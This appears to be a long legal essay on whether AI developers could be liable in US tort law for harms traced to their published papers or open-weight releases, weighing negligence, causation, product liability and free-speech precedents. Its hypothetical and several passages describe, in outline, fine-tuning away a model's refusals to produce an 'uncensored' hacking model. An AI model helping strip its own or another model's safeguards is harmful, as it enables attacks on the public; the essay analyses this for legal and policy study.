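# Tracing risk from published AI research and released model weights back to the developer

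## The question and the legal tests behind it

AI developers publish papers on new findings and training methods, and some also release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, for anyone to download. Other people build on this work, mostly to useful or harmless ends. If one of them causes a catastrophe, or comes close, somebody will ask how much of it to attribute to the developer who published first. US courts have old rules for harm that results from several people's actions in sequence, but little experience applying them to AI. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, the first large batch of injury suits over general-purpose models mostly concerns chatbot users who killed themselves.

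In a hypothetical case, Company A publishes a paper showing that a certain kind of training makes models much better at finding security holes in software. Six months later it posts the weights of a model trained that way, with safeguards that make the model refuse to help attack a network. Company A is the originating developer. A hobbyist downloads the weights, fine-tunes them (trains them a little further) on examples in which the model complies with such requests, and posts the altered copy under a new name. The hobbyist is a downstream developer, and the copy is a derivative model. An attacker who has never heard of Company A downloads the copy and uses it to shut down a city's water system, and people die. Nobody can find the attacker and the hobbyist has no money, so the victims' families sue Company A.

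### What each publication gives away

If Company A had published only the paper, its readers would have learned that this kind of training works and roughly why. To turn that knowledge into a weapon, someone would still have had to collect data, rent many chips and find people who know how to train large models.

A fuller publication also describes the method. In reinforcement learning from verifiable reward, for example, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. Ramakrishnan credits this method with most of the recent improvement in models' coding and mathematics. A reader who knows the method can skip much of the trial and error but still needs a model to train and the hardware to train it on.

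Someone who downloads the weights gets a working system without a training run, and can run, copy and alter it. In the hypothetical case, the attacker is running a slightly altered version of Company A's own weights, whereas an attacker who had only read the paper would be running a system made by someone other than Company A.

Company A loses control of an idea or a recipe as soon as people read it, but it can keep some control of a model by holding the weights on its own machines and letting people send requests through a website or a programming interface. It can then see what users ask for, suspend the ones who worry it, and fix flaws that turn up later. It can even let downstream developers fine-tune the model through the interface and still cut off the resulting copies. This control is far from perfect, because fine-tuning through an interface can strip safeguards too, and the company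 has to notice a problem before it can act. There are also arrangements in between, such as giving the weights to trusted researchers and only the interface to the public.

Open-weight release, which means posting the weights for anyone to download, permanently ends all of that. Company A can delete the file from the hosting site, but copies already downloaded keep working, and the company can't send out a fix for them. The safeguards are part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can train the safeguards away, as one group of researchers did cheaply with Meta's Llama 2. Other researchers are trying to build safeguards that can't be trained away, but Ramakrishnan concludes that they have not succeeded and may never do so.

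People often find better ways of getting results out of a model after its release, through light fine-tuning or extra software wrapped around it. So Company A has to make its decision when it knows least about what its model can do, and it cannot act on anything it learns afterwards.

Open release can still be a good idea, and a court judging whether a release was careless has to weigh its benefits. Outside researchers can examine the inside of an open model in ways that an interface does not allow, smaller firms get an alternative to a few large suppliers, and defenders get the same tools as attackers.

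### Four tests for an injury claim

The usual claim in a case like this is negligence, liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Negligence law varies by state, but the elements are much the same everywhere. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, sets them out for AI: the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and by doing so caused an actual injury, in two separate senses of "caused". The injured person must show that the claim is more likely than not true. Judges also rely on the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the case law published by the American Law Institute, though they are free to ignore them. The Second Restatement dates from the 1960s and 1970s, and the Third, for physical harm, from 2010.

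The duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, and without one the claim fails. Under the modern default in section 7 of the Third Restatement, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has to take reasonable care. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the companies building the most advanced models owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract, and it covers how they develop, store and release their systems. So it does not matter that the families never dealt with Company A. Choi is a little more cautious and thinks some courts might find no duty toward distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen at the time of release.

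The case for a duty looks much weaker for the paper alone. Publishing research does literally add to the risk, but judges can decline on public policy grounds to recognise a duty for a whole category of conduct. The prospect of juries deciding which papers were too dangerous to publish is a strong reason to do so.

Breach is the failure to take the care that a reasonably prudent person would have taken. Choi points out that this standard makes no allowance for amateurs. An unpaid hobbyist has to know what a reasonable AI modeller would know, so the hobbyist who stripped the safeguards can also be in breach. He also suggests that, because AI developers have not yet agreed on good practice, courts might do better with the standard they use for doctors, which measures conduct against the profession's actual customs.

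A jury would want to know whether Company A had tried to train away its own safeguards before posting the weights, to see what was left. It would also ask whether the company could have let the operators of water systems and power grids use the model first, to find and fix weaknesses in those systems. Company A would point to the benefits of openness and its competitors' practices.

The decision to release a model might itself breach the company's duty of care, even if the company ran every test. The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law handles this question badly, because judges look at the precautions a defendant took while doing something dangerous and seldom at the choice to do it. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lance v. Wyeth*, under which a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is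 too harmful for anyone to take. His argument seems stronger for weights, because posting them and keeping them behind an interface are two ways of releasing the same model, and courts commonly consider in negligence cases whether a defendant chose the riskier of two options.

The families then have to show but-for causation, which Robertson (2009) describes as whether the defendant's wrongful conduct was necessary for the injury in suit. Every link in the invented chain might meet this test, if there would have been no model without the paper, no modified copy without the weights, and no attack without the copy. But every link might also fail it. Another laboratory may have been weeks from the same idea, and the attacker may have had two other models on the same laptop that would have worked. For a paper, the families have to work out how the field would have developed without it, and few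 of them could show a probability above 50 per cent that the harm would not have happened anyway.

Open weights also make evidence harder to gather. A company that runs its model behind an interface can keep logs, but when an attacker uses a downloaded copy, the developer has no record of it, and the victims may be unable to show which model was involved. Ramakrishnan points out that this difficulty of proof gives developers a reason to prefer open release, even though it is riskier.

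The families must also show that the careless part of Company A's conduct caused the deaths. If Company A carelessly skipped a test, they must show that running it would have changed something, for instance that Company A would have seen the result and withheld the weights. Weil expects the opacity of AI models to defeat many such claims. Ramakrishnan replies that courts relax this requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. His best example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That rule would help the families a great deal, though Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's version may be unusually generous.

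An attack has many but-for causes, including the attacker's parents and the maker of the laptop. Courts therefore also require a proximate cause, which limits the but-for causes a person is legally responsible for. The name is misleading because the cause that counts is often not the nearest one in time or place. Partly for that reason, the Third Restatement replaced it with "scope of liability", as Open Casebook explains, though judges and lawyers mostly still say "proximate cause". Section 29 of the Third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious", meaning wrongful under tort law. If Company A's release was careless because the model could help people break into computer networks, the rule covers a break-in but not a death from a bad recipe for home-canned beans that the same model supplied.

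### When the last step is a crime

Most people instinctively blame the attacker. Robertson's *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others* describes two defences that reflect this instinct, and defendants usually combine them. The first is that nobody has a general duty to protect other people. The second is that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act that courts treat as ending the earlier person's responsibility. An opinion in CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* justifies the no-duty rule on the grounds that it is unfair to make private citizens answer for crimes they had no reason to expect, and that people may normally assume others will obey the law.

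Both arguments weaken when the crime was the very risk that made the defendant careless. Under Section 449 of the Second Restatement, which the Michigan Supreme Court quotes in full in *Johnston v. Harris*, a third person's act, even a crime, does not relieve the defendant if the likelihood of that act is "the hazard or one of the hazards which makes the actor negligent". In an everyday example from Goldberg and Zipursky's *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009), Owen gives his car keys to Duncan, who is plainly drunk, and Duncan runs someone down. Everyone would call Owen careless because Duncan was likely to drive dangerously.

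The rule applies only if the defendant was negligent because of what the third person might do. It does not settle whether posting weights is negligent.

The Third Restatement leads to much the same result without the phrase "superseding cause". Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits the improper conduct" of someone else. Section 34 applies the rule of section 29 to cases where an independent act also helped cause the harm. The first wrongdoer is still liable for the harms whose risk made the conduct wrongful.

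Goldberg and Zipursky explain the change with train examples. An engineer fails to sound his horn, and a careless driver bumps another car onto the tracks in front of him. Under the old approach, the careless driver was the last wrongdoer and the engineer was not liable. Under section 34, both may be liable, and a jury divides the damages between them. Suppose instead that a badly made car stalls on the tracks, and an engineer who wants to kill deliberately hits it despite having plenty of time to stop. The car's maker is not liable for the death because nobody could have foreseen it, any more than a sinkhole opening under the car. The engineer's wickedness is not the reason.

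Company A would have difficulty arguing that a cyberattack using a hacking model stripped of its safeguards was unforeseeable, because it trained the model to refuse such requests and leading developers have publicly promised to guard against this kind of misuse. Choi notes that courts have sometimes treated even malicious hijackers as a foreseeable danger. Lower courts use similar reasoning outside technology. In a rescuer's suit against a cab company, an appeals court took the view that a crime does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable and the harm lay within the risks to be expected. The Colorado Supreme Court (2024) summarised that rule but was not stating it as its own.

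The hobbyist's role is harder to assess. Choi regards retraining by third parties as one of the developer's better arguments, at least where the new model behaves very differently from the old one. Much should depend on what the hobbyist did. Stripping out refusals is the best-known danger of open weights, so section 449 clearly covers it if the release was careless at all. If the hobbyist had spent months teaching the model a skill it never had, Company A could fairly argue that the dangerous part was someone else's work.

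Ramakrishnan gives a milder example in which a developer gives its weights to a university, which fine-tunes them badly into a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay unless the developer had some reason to think the university was careless.

The authority of the Third Restatement's rules is disputed. Goldberg and Zipursky argue that sections 19 and 34, read with section 37 (which confines the no-duty rule to people who did nothing to create the risk), amount to a general duty not to make other people's wrongdoing more likely, which they say the case law does not support. On their reading of the Restatement, a man who cosigns a car loan for a friend with a history of road rage could owe damages to anyone the friend hits. In 1995 the Illinois Supreme Court rejected a roughly similar claim against a cosigner.

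They also see a dispute over whether the judge or the jury decides. Foreseeability is normally a question for the jury, but the judge decides duty and can dismiss a case before trial, so a developer would much rather argue about duty.

The Third Restatement leaves judges some room for that. A comment to section 19 covers ordinary, accepted activities that wrongdoers sometimes exploit, such as putting up roadside displays or selling cars and guns. It allows a court to ask first whether public policy supports any duty. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

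The invented case may well depend on whether posting weights belongs in that group. Andrew Ng, the computer scientist and AI entrepreneur, has argued that liability should arise only from specific applications, never from the general-purpose model underneath. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to hold that developers should never be liable for foreseeable misuse, but he also expects that judges will have to limit the duty in many cases, and he does not say where. The comparison with car dealers looks strained for highly capable weights, because a dealer sells one car to one buyer, and the state can take away that buyer's licence.

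### Liability after a harm, risk before one

All of these tests require an injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The driver may get a ticket, but nobody can sue for negligence. Similarly, a company that releases extremely dangerous weights owes nothing in tort if nobody is injured.

Someone deciding whether to release a model, or whether to allow its release, faces a different question, namely how much the release would raise the chance of a disaster. This is usually called marginal risk, the risk with the release minus the risk without it. OpenAI, for example, tried to estimate it before releasing its gpt-oss models. Nobody can recall released weights, so only an estimate made before release can change the decision.

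The two questions can have very different answers. Suppose ten attacks on water systems would succeed each year without Company A's weights, and fifteen succeed with them. If the victims have only these rates to go on, each can show a one-in-three chance that the release made the difference, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard. All fifteen lose, and Company A pays nothing for the five extra attacks. If the weights raise the number to twenty-five, each victim can show a 60 per cent chance. All twenty-five can win on this point, and Company A pays for ten attacks that would have happened anyway. Relaxing the burden of proof would change these results but would not make the damages match the added risk.

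For ordinary accidents this roughness may be tolerable, and a jury that finds several defendants at fault can divide the damages between them afterwards. Each developer's share needs to be worked out in advance because some harms, often called uninsurable risks, are too large for anyone to pay for. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of doing $200 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most the $5 billion it has, so its expected loss from a lawsuit is only $50 million, one fortieth of the expected harm. The law professor Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, argues for strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm they cause however careful they had been, but a bankrupt company still could not pay in full. Some proposals would therefore charge developers for their uninsurable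 risk before the disaster, for instance through punitive damages in smaller cases. Whoever sets the charge has to split the $2 billion between the company that wrote the paper, the company that posted the weights and the hobbyist who altered them, because charging each of them for the whole risk would collect $6 billion.

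## The murder manual, the mushroom guide and the gun files

Before a court can divide liability between whoever wrote the paper and whoever posted the weights, it has to decide whether the Constitution allows damages for publishing. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and a damages award counts as government action even in a private lawsuit. FIRE, a free-speech advocacy group, traces this principle to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). An Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over an advertisement that got some facts about him wrong, and the Supreme Court refused to treat the case as a purely private dispute. Company A, the developer in the hypothetical attack on a water system, would therefore plead the First Amendment at the outset. If it won on that point, the families' case would end before the court considered breach or causation.

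### A manual for contract killers

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her severely disabled eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, in Maryland. Mildred's former husband had hired Perry in order to get Trevor's medical settlement of about $2 million. Perry had ordered *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* from a small publisher, Paladin Enterprises. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. According to Quimbee's summary of the case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Paladin's catalogue advertisement aimed to entice criminals to buy the book and follow its instructions.

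Paladin wanted a quick ruling that the First Amendment protected the book whatever the facts were. For that purpose, it conceded that Perry had followed the book's instructions and that Paladin had assisted him in these murders. It also conceded that it had marketed the book partly to criminals, and had known and intended that they would promptly use it to plan and commit murders for hire. But it maintained that it was also selling to crime novelists, police officers and people who liked reading about crime.

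The trial judge ruled for Paladin under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which lets the government punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. In November 1997 the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and its neighbours, reversed the ruling. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects people who argue that crime is justified, whereas *Hit Man* taught readers how to commit it. Courts had long punished people who helped criminals with words, including a man who sold drug-making instructions by post and several people who coached taxpayers in filing false returns. Luttig thought the same principle applied to help printed in a book.

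Luttig also accepted that the First Amendment may sometimes bar liability that rests on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that somebody could misuse the information. This limit matters more to AI developers than the result of the case does. He expected newspapers and broadcasters to be safe when a criminal copied something they had reported, because a plaintiff could almost never show that they meant to help the criminal. Even without Paladin's concessions, he thought a jury could infer that intent from the book's tone, its marketing and its lack of any obvious lawful use.

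The ruling only allowed a trial, and Paladin settled in 1999 before one began, paying the families and withdrawing the book. So no jury decided whether Perry would have managed the murders without the manual. Paladin had conceded the point for the appeal, but the families could have found it hard to prove at trial.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

A publisher can also cause serious injuries by accident. In 1988 two people picked and ate wild mushrooms that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. They sued G. P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States, but had not written or edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Putnam.

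The main claim was strict liability for selling a defective product. The judges distinguished a book's paper and print, which may be a product, from its ideas, which are not. In an example from FIRE, a reader could sue over an exploding binding but not over bad advice. The judges feared that strict liability would scare people off writing about anything that might lead to injury, even how to cut trees or keep bees. They also rejected the negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what its authors write. They were interpreting tort law with the First Amendment in mind and did not hold that the Constitution forbids such suits.

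The mushroom pickers had a good counterexample in the charts that pilots use to land by instruments. Several courts had already applied strict product liability to these charts, which are also just information on paper. *Aetna Casualty v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from a crash on the approach to Las Vegas. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side in drawings of the same size, although one covered five times the distance of the other. The Ninth Circuit upheld a finding that the chart was defective, even though its figures were correct.

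The same court went further in *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985). World Airways and relatives of people who died in a crash in Alaska sued the US government and the chart company, Jeppesen. The government had written the faulty landing procedure, and Jeppesen argued that it had merely republished an official text. The court held that Jeppesen could still be strictly liable because it had turned the text into a graphic chart and presented the chart to pilots as complete.

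In *Winter* the judges did not reject the earlier chart cases. They compared a chart to a compass, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software that fails to do its job might be treated like a chart.

Under this comparison, Company A's paper is like a book about compasses, and its weights are like a compass. *Brocklesby* is also comparable to a case where someone else builds a model from a paper, because the company that made the usable product could not escape liability by pointing to the text it had started from.

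### An article about the hydrogen bomb

Both of those suits came after the injuries, but in 1979 the US government tried to stop a publication in advance. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, was about to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had pieced it together from unclassified sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine wanted to show how little the secrecy around these weapons hid. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it.

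American judges very rarely ban a publication before it appears, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a leaked government history of the Vietnam War. Judge Robert Warren thought this case was different because the Pentagon Papers were history and no statute had authorised a ban on them. He accepted that Morland's article was not a do-it-yourself guide and that only a heavily industrialised country could build such a bomb, but he thought the article could save a medium-sized country some time. Because a mistaken ruling for the magazine might be impossible to undo, he issued the injunction in March 1979.

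The secret came out before the end of the year. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found mistakenly declassified reports on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Then Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed it on 16 September 1979. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. The appeals court never ruled on whether Judge Warren had been right.

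Hansen's letter also shows why it is hard to blame whoever first publishes an idea for later harm. If an amateur could work out much the same design from open sources, it would be very difficult to prove that a country got its bomb because of Morland. It is also very difficult to prove that harm resulted from a particular machine-learning paper when several laboratories are working on the same problem.

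Nobody could rebuild Company A's weights from library research, because they come from a particular training run. An order forbidding the company to post them would therefore stay useful as long as the company held the only copy and nobody else released a comparable model. After one upload, the order would be as useless as Judge Warren's was on 17 September. Governments have mostly preferred persuasion to court orders for papers. In 2011, for example, US advisers asked two journals to omit details from papers on H5N1 bird flu.

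### The inventor's recipe

Seven years before the *Progressive* case, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon considered dangerous instructions in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He defended a strong principle, which he named after John Stuart Mill, that rules out certain reasons for restricting speech, including that it persuaded someone a harmful act was worth doing. A person who acts on an argument has weighed it and made up his own mind, and in Scanlon's view that judgment supersedes the speaker's contribution. The law has a similar idea, the superseding cause. Scanlon did not extend his reasoning to someone who knowingly gives a robber the combination of the safe.

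Scanlon gave the example of a misanthropic inventor who discovers a simple way to make nerve gas at home. He thought it obvious that the law could stop the inventor from printing the recipe on handbills or broadcasting it on television, just as it could stop him from handing out samples of the gas. Sharing either the recipe or the gas would greatly increase most people's power to hurt one another, and Scanlon thought it made no difference that sharing the recipe was a form of expression.

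Even someone who wants to put persuasion largely out of the state's reach can agree that technical instructions are different when they supply the means of doing harm. So Company A couldn't win the argument with a defender of free speech merely by saying that its file was information. Scanlon later came to think his principle too rigid, but dropping it gives the state more room to restrict speech, so the point about instructions still holds.

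The example is also extreme, because the recipe works, anyone can follow it, and nobody seems to have a good use for it. Very few machine learning papers are like that. Weights come closer, because a user doesn't have to understand or build anything, but they have many good uses. Scanlon was also asking only whether the state may restrict the recipe. His argument removes one objection to a restriction, but somebody still has to show that the restriction does more good than harm. His argument also leaves open whether the inventor would owe damages to a victim.

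### Files that print a gun

Gun files are the closest thing American courts have seen to open weights, since the user only has to feed the file to a machine. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, makes files for printing guns at home, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. When it posted the Liberator files in 2013, the State Department told it to take them down, saying this might be an unlicensed export of weapons data. The company sued and reached a settlement in 2018. New Jersey entered the dispute that year, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts.

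The state's attorney general threatened to sue, and in November 2018 the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital models that someone could use to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Since 2020 the company has again distributed the files through its website, but it screens visitors and turns away people in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

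Much of the litigation concerned which court should hear the case. A Texas judge transferred the claims against New Jersey to a federal court there. The appeals court for Texas called the transfer a mistake and asked for the claims back, but the New Jersey judge declined. Judge Michael Shipp, who took over after that judge retired, dismissed the First Amendment claims in 2023 because the company had not said enough about its files. The company refused his offer to let it add detail. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, upheld the dismissal. Its opinion, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), is the fullest recent treatment of when working code counts as speech.

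Three older decisions had made the phrase "code is speech" popular. Two came from lawsuits by professors who wanted to publish encryption programs without an export licence. The US government has since tried export rules on closed model weights as well. In *Bernstein* (1999) the Ninth Circuit held that encryption source code, which people can read, was expressive because cryptographers used it to state ideas exactly and to check one another's work. It took no view on object code, the machine-language version that a computer runs. The court later withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never happened.

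In *Junger* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and nearby states, protected source code in general. It compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. On this view, what the code can do matters only later, when the court decides how much regulation to allow.

*Corley* (2001) concerned a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit in New York held that whether code is speech depends on who is communicating with whom. A programmer's instructions to a computer are never speech, a program's communication with an ordinary user sometimes is, and code that programmers exchange with each other is, even if it is object code. The defendant still lost because the law applied to his program based on its ability to unlock DVDs, which the court held was not speech.

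Krause agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use expresses or communicates ideas. She rejected the comparison with a musical score because playing music is always expressive, while code can simply make something happen. Borrowing from the law professor Orin Kerr, she pointed out that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a constitutional right to do it. Courts should look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code communicates, if anything.

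She also relied on the chart passage in *Winter*, which she read as a reason to leave navigational charts outside the First Amendment. This stretches *Winter* somewhat, because the judges there were deciding what counts as a product under tort law. The two questions are related, but a book can fall outside product liability for reasons that have little to do with free speech, and a court could call something a product and still give it some constitutional protection.

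The company lost, but the panel did not decide whether its files are speech. The complaint listed file types without explaining which were ready to print or what any of them conveyed to a reader, so the panel could not apply its test. Campaigners on both sides made more of the result than that. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) gives the gun-control side's reading in its title. The company's co-plaintiff, the Second Amendment Foundation, attributed the dismissal largely to technicalities in *SAF FILES PETITION FOR REHEARING IN NEW JERSEY 3D PRINTING LAWSUIT* (2026). The Foundation is nearer the truth about these particular files, but the panel's test is substantive, and federal trial judges in three states now have to apply it.

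The Third Circuit refused in April to rehear the case, Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. In August Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". New Jersey had waived its right to reply, but the Court has told it to respond by 26 October 2026, according to Edwards (2026) in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*. A single justice can request a response, so the request is only a weak sign that the Court will take the case.

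### Intent, accuracy and audience

The families suing Company A would get little help from *Rice*. Paladin lost the appeal because it had conceded that it wanted murderers to use its book, whereas Company A trained its model to refuse. Company A did know that somebody might strip out the refusals, but Luttig thought that kind of knowledge might not be enough. Congress drew a similar line in a 1999 law on bomb-making information. The law applies to people who spread the information intending that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence, and to people who give it to a particular person knowing that he plans such a crime. A company that posts a file publicly, with no particular criminal in mind, does neither.

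The hobbyist who removed the refusals might be closer to Paladin, depending on how he advertised his copy. Many people remove refusals because they are tired of being told no, and offering an "uncensored" model for general use isn't the same as offering to help attackers. If he recommended his copy for breaking into networks, his page would closely resemble Paladin's catalogue.

Luttig's limit is a problem for any negligence claim, because the claim against Company A rests entirely on foreseeable misuse. If what the company published is fully protected as speech, the company has a defence that could end the case. A research paper almost certainly has that protection, because it conveys ideas to readers, who then decide what to do with them, and it has obvious lawful uses. A judge who allowed a negligence suit over the paper would also put at risk the papers that people most want laboratories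 to write, such as reports that a safeguard fails. For example, a paper that warns developers how cheaply fine-tuning removes refusals is also useful to the hobbyist.

The reasoning about accuracy in *Winter* doesn't transfer well to Company A's paper, which would cause harm because it was right, whereas the mushroom guide hurt its readers because it was wrong. The judges' worry about frightening off authors still applies, probably with more force, since an author can check facts but can't check what every reader will do with them. However, the mushroom pickers chose to trust the book, while people who drink a city's water make no such choice about a paper on training methods, so a rule for disappointed readers is of little help in their case.

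Putnam is also an odd comparison for Company A, because it only sold what others had written. Websites that host other people's models are more like Putnam.

Applying the chart cases to weights raises the opposite difficulty. The charts failed the pilots who used them, but Company A's model did what the attacker wanted. The families could hardly call it defective in the way a misleading chart is. They would have to bring a design claim, arguing that the company should have built or released the model differently. Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that most courts judge design claims by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. A jury would make a similar inquiry in a negligence case, so calling the weights a product might change the outcome less than either side expects.

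Publishing to everybody is evidence against criminal intent, because the publisher usually has innocent readers in mind. But a wider audience can also increase the harm, as when Scanlon's inventor goes on television instead of telling one friend. Many people may read a paper that only a few well-equipped laboratories can use. With weights, the number of people who can use them is much closer to the number who can download them. A developer could reduce that number by checking who is asking, as Defense Distributed does, though an approved customer can still pass the file on.

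### Whether weights are speech

Model weights differ from papers most clearly in that a computer can run them, and the dispute over whether the First Amendment covers weights is mainly about this difference.

The case for coverage begins with how researchers use weights. They download a model to look inside it, compare it with others and test its makers' published claims, and a laboratory that posts a model is partly showing colleagues what it has done. The cryptographers in *Bernstein* used source code in a similar way. Weights look more like object code, because nobody can read them as one reads a program, but *Corley* extended coverage to object code when programmers exchange it. People also use models to write, and the Supreme Court has protected the means of producing speech as well as the speech, as when it struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' paper and ink in 1983.

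FIRE also argues that the threat of liability for what chatbots tell their users would push developers to block whole subjects, because a developer can't review everything its model might say as a newspaper can review each sentence before printing it. Someone who accepts this for chatbots may also worry that liability for open weights would push developers to stop releasing them, and that lawful users would then lose a way of writing and researching that no company can monitor.

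On the other side, training produced the numbers, and no one chose them to express an idea. The developers' ideas are in the paper, which the state can leave alone. Most people who download weights never look at the numbers. They load the file into a program and run it, which in *Corley*'s terms is an instruction to a computer. Weights can teach a researcher something, but so can the bank robbery in Kerr's example.

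Under the factors Krause listed, a researcher who sends a model to another laboratory for study has a good claim to coverage, and somebody who sells a hacking model has a poor one. An open-weight release combines the two cases, because the same upload reaches interpretability researchers, small businesses and attackers. The Third Circuit did not explain how to treat a single act of publication with both expressive and functional uses. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of getting protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. For weights, protection may depend on whose use the judge has in mind.

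Krause also made two remarks that would help the families, although neither was necessary to the decision. She wrote that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional, and that the First Amendment does not give manufacturers absolute protection from tort suits when defective code in their products causes damage.

Company A could lose the case even if the First Amendment covers its release of the model. *Junger* and *Corley* both called for intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction survives if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden much more speech than necessary. A judgment that the company carelessly released a model able to break into networks would rest on what the model does, not on any opinion the company expressed. This is much like *Corley*, where the law survived.

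The company's best reply would be that the negligence standard is too vague. New Jersey's law survived a vagueness challenge partly because it covers a narrow category of files and describes what they must be able to do. Under a standard of reasonable care, a developer has no such description in advance. A statute that named particular capabilities would therefore be easier to defend as a restriction on speech than an open-ended negligence suit.

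Sharkey, a law professor, argues that courts should treat AI as a product because of the scale of harm it can do, much as courts early in the twentieth century let people injured by cars sue the manufacturers directly. She also thinks a developer may be responsible for what others add to its model. She relies mainly on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), in which workers sued a manufacturer over equipment it had shipped without asbestos parts, but to which other companies' asbestos parts were later added. The Supreme Court held that the manufacturer could have a duty to warn. By analogy, Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might have to warn people or build in safeguards once it learns that users are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material.

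The analogy is weaker than it looks. *DeVries* was a maritime case, and the Court limited the duty to products that don't work as intended without the dangerous part. Company A's model works as intended with its refusals in place. To hold the company liable for the hobbyist's alteration, a court would have to drop that limit and rely on how easy and predictable the alteration was.

FIRE objects to the product label in suits over information that a chatbot gives to someone who then acts on it. It allows that an AI agent that acts in the world may raise different questions. The water-system attack is closer to that case, since nobody was injured by believing what the model said. The free-speech defence would be considerably stronger if the attacker had only asked the model for an explanation and done the rest by hand.

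## Fertiliser bombs, stolen anthrax and trafficked guns

If a court treats Company A's weights as something functional rather than as speech, the families' suit will resemble older ones against companies whose products criminals turned into weapons. Those companies have mostly won, and the main exception involves anthrax.

### Fertiliser

On 26 February 1993 terrorists set off a bomb in the garage under the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. They had made it from ammonium nitrate, urea and nitric acid. Ammonium nitrate and urea are ordinary fertilisers, and neither was explosive as the manufacturers sold it. To become explosive, ammonium nitrate must be mixed with fuel oil or something similar, and urea with nitric acid and water. The Port Authority, which owned the buildings, sued three companies that it said had made or sold the two fertilisers.

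There was a good deal of evidence that the danger was known. An accidental explosion of ammonium nitrate killed 468 people at Texas City in 1947, and anti-war protesters later used the same chemical to bomb a building at the University of Wisconsin. Bombers had used urea in the Middle East, South America and Pakistan. Peru banned sales of both fertilisers in 1992 because the Shining Path guerrillas were making explosives from them.

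The Port Authority could also point to a cheap precaution. In 1968 Samuel Porter patented a way to make ammonium nitrate fertiliser non-detonable by mixing in 5 to 10 per cent of another fertiliser, and from 1985 anyone could use the method free of charge. Several American states considered requiring similar measures, as Britain and Ireland already did, but the bills failed. The Port Authority blamed opposition from manufacturers. A National Research Council committee later doubted that any practical additive would work reliably, but the companies won the case without having to prove that.

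The fertiliser makers won on a motion to dismiss, so the judges had to assume that everything the Port Authority alleged was true. In the Third Circuit's *Port Auths. of NY & NJ v. Arcadian Corp* (1999), Judge Jane Roth held that the companies owed the Port Authority no duty. The maker of a raw material that is not itself dangerous does not have to stop a buyer from building something dangerous with it, and a manufacturer does not have to prevent a criminal use unrelated to the product's purpose.

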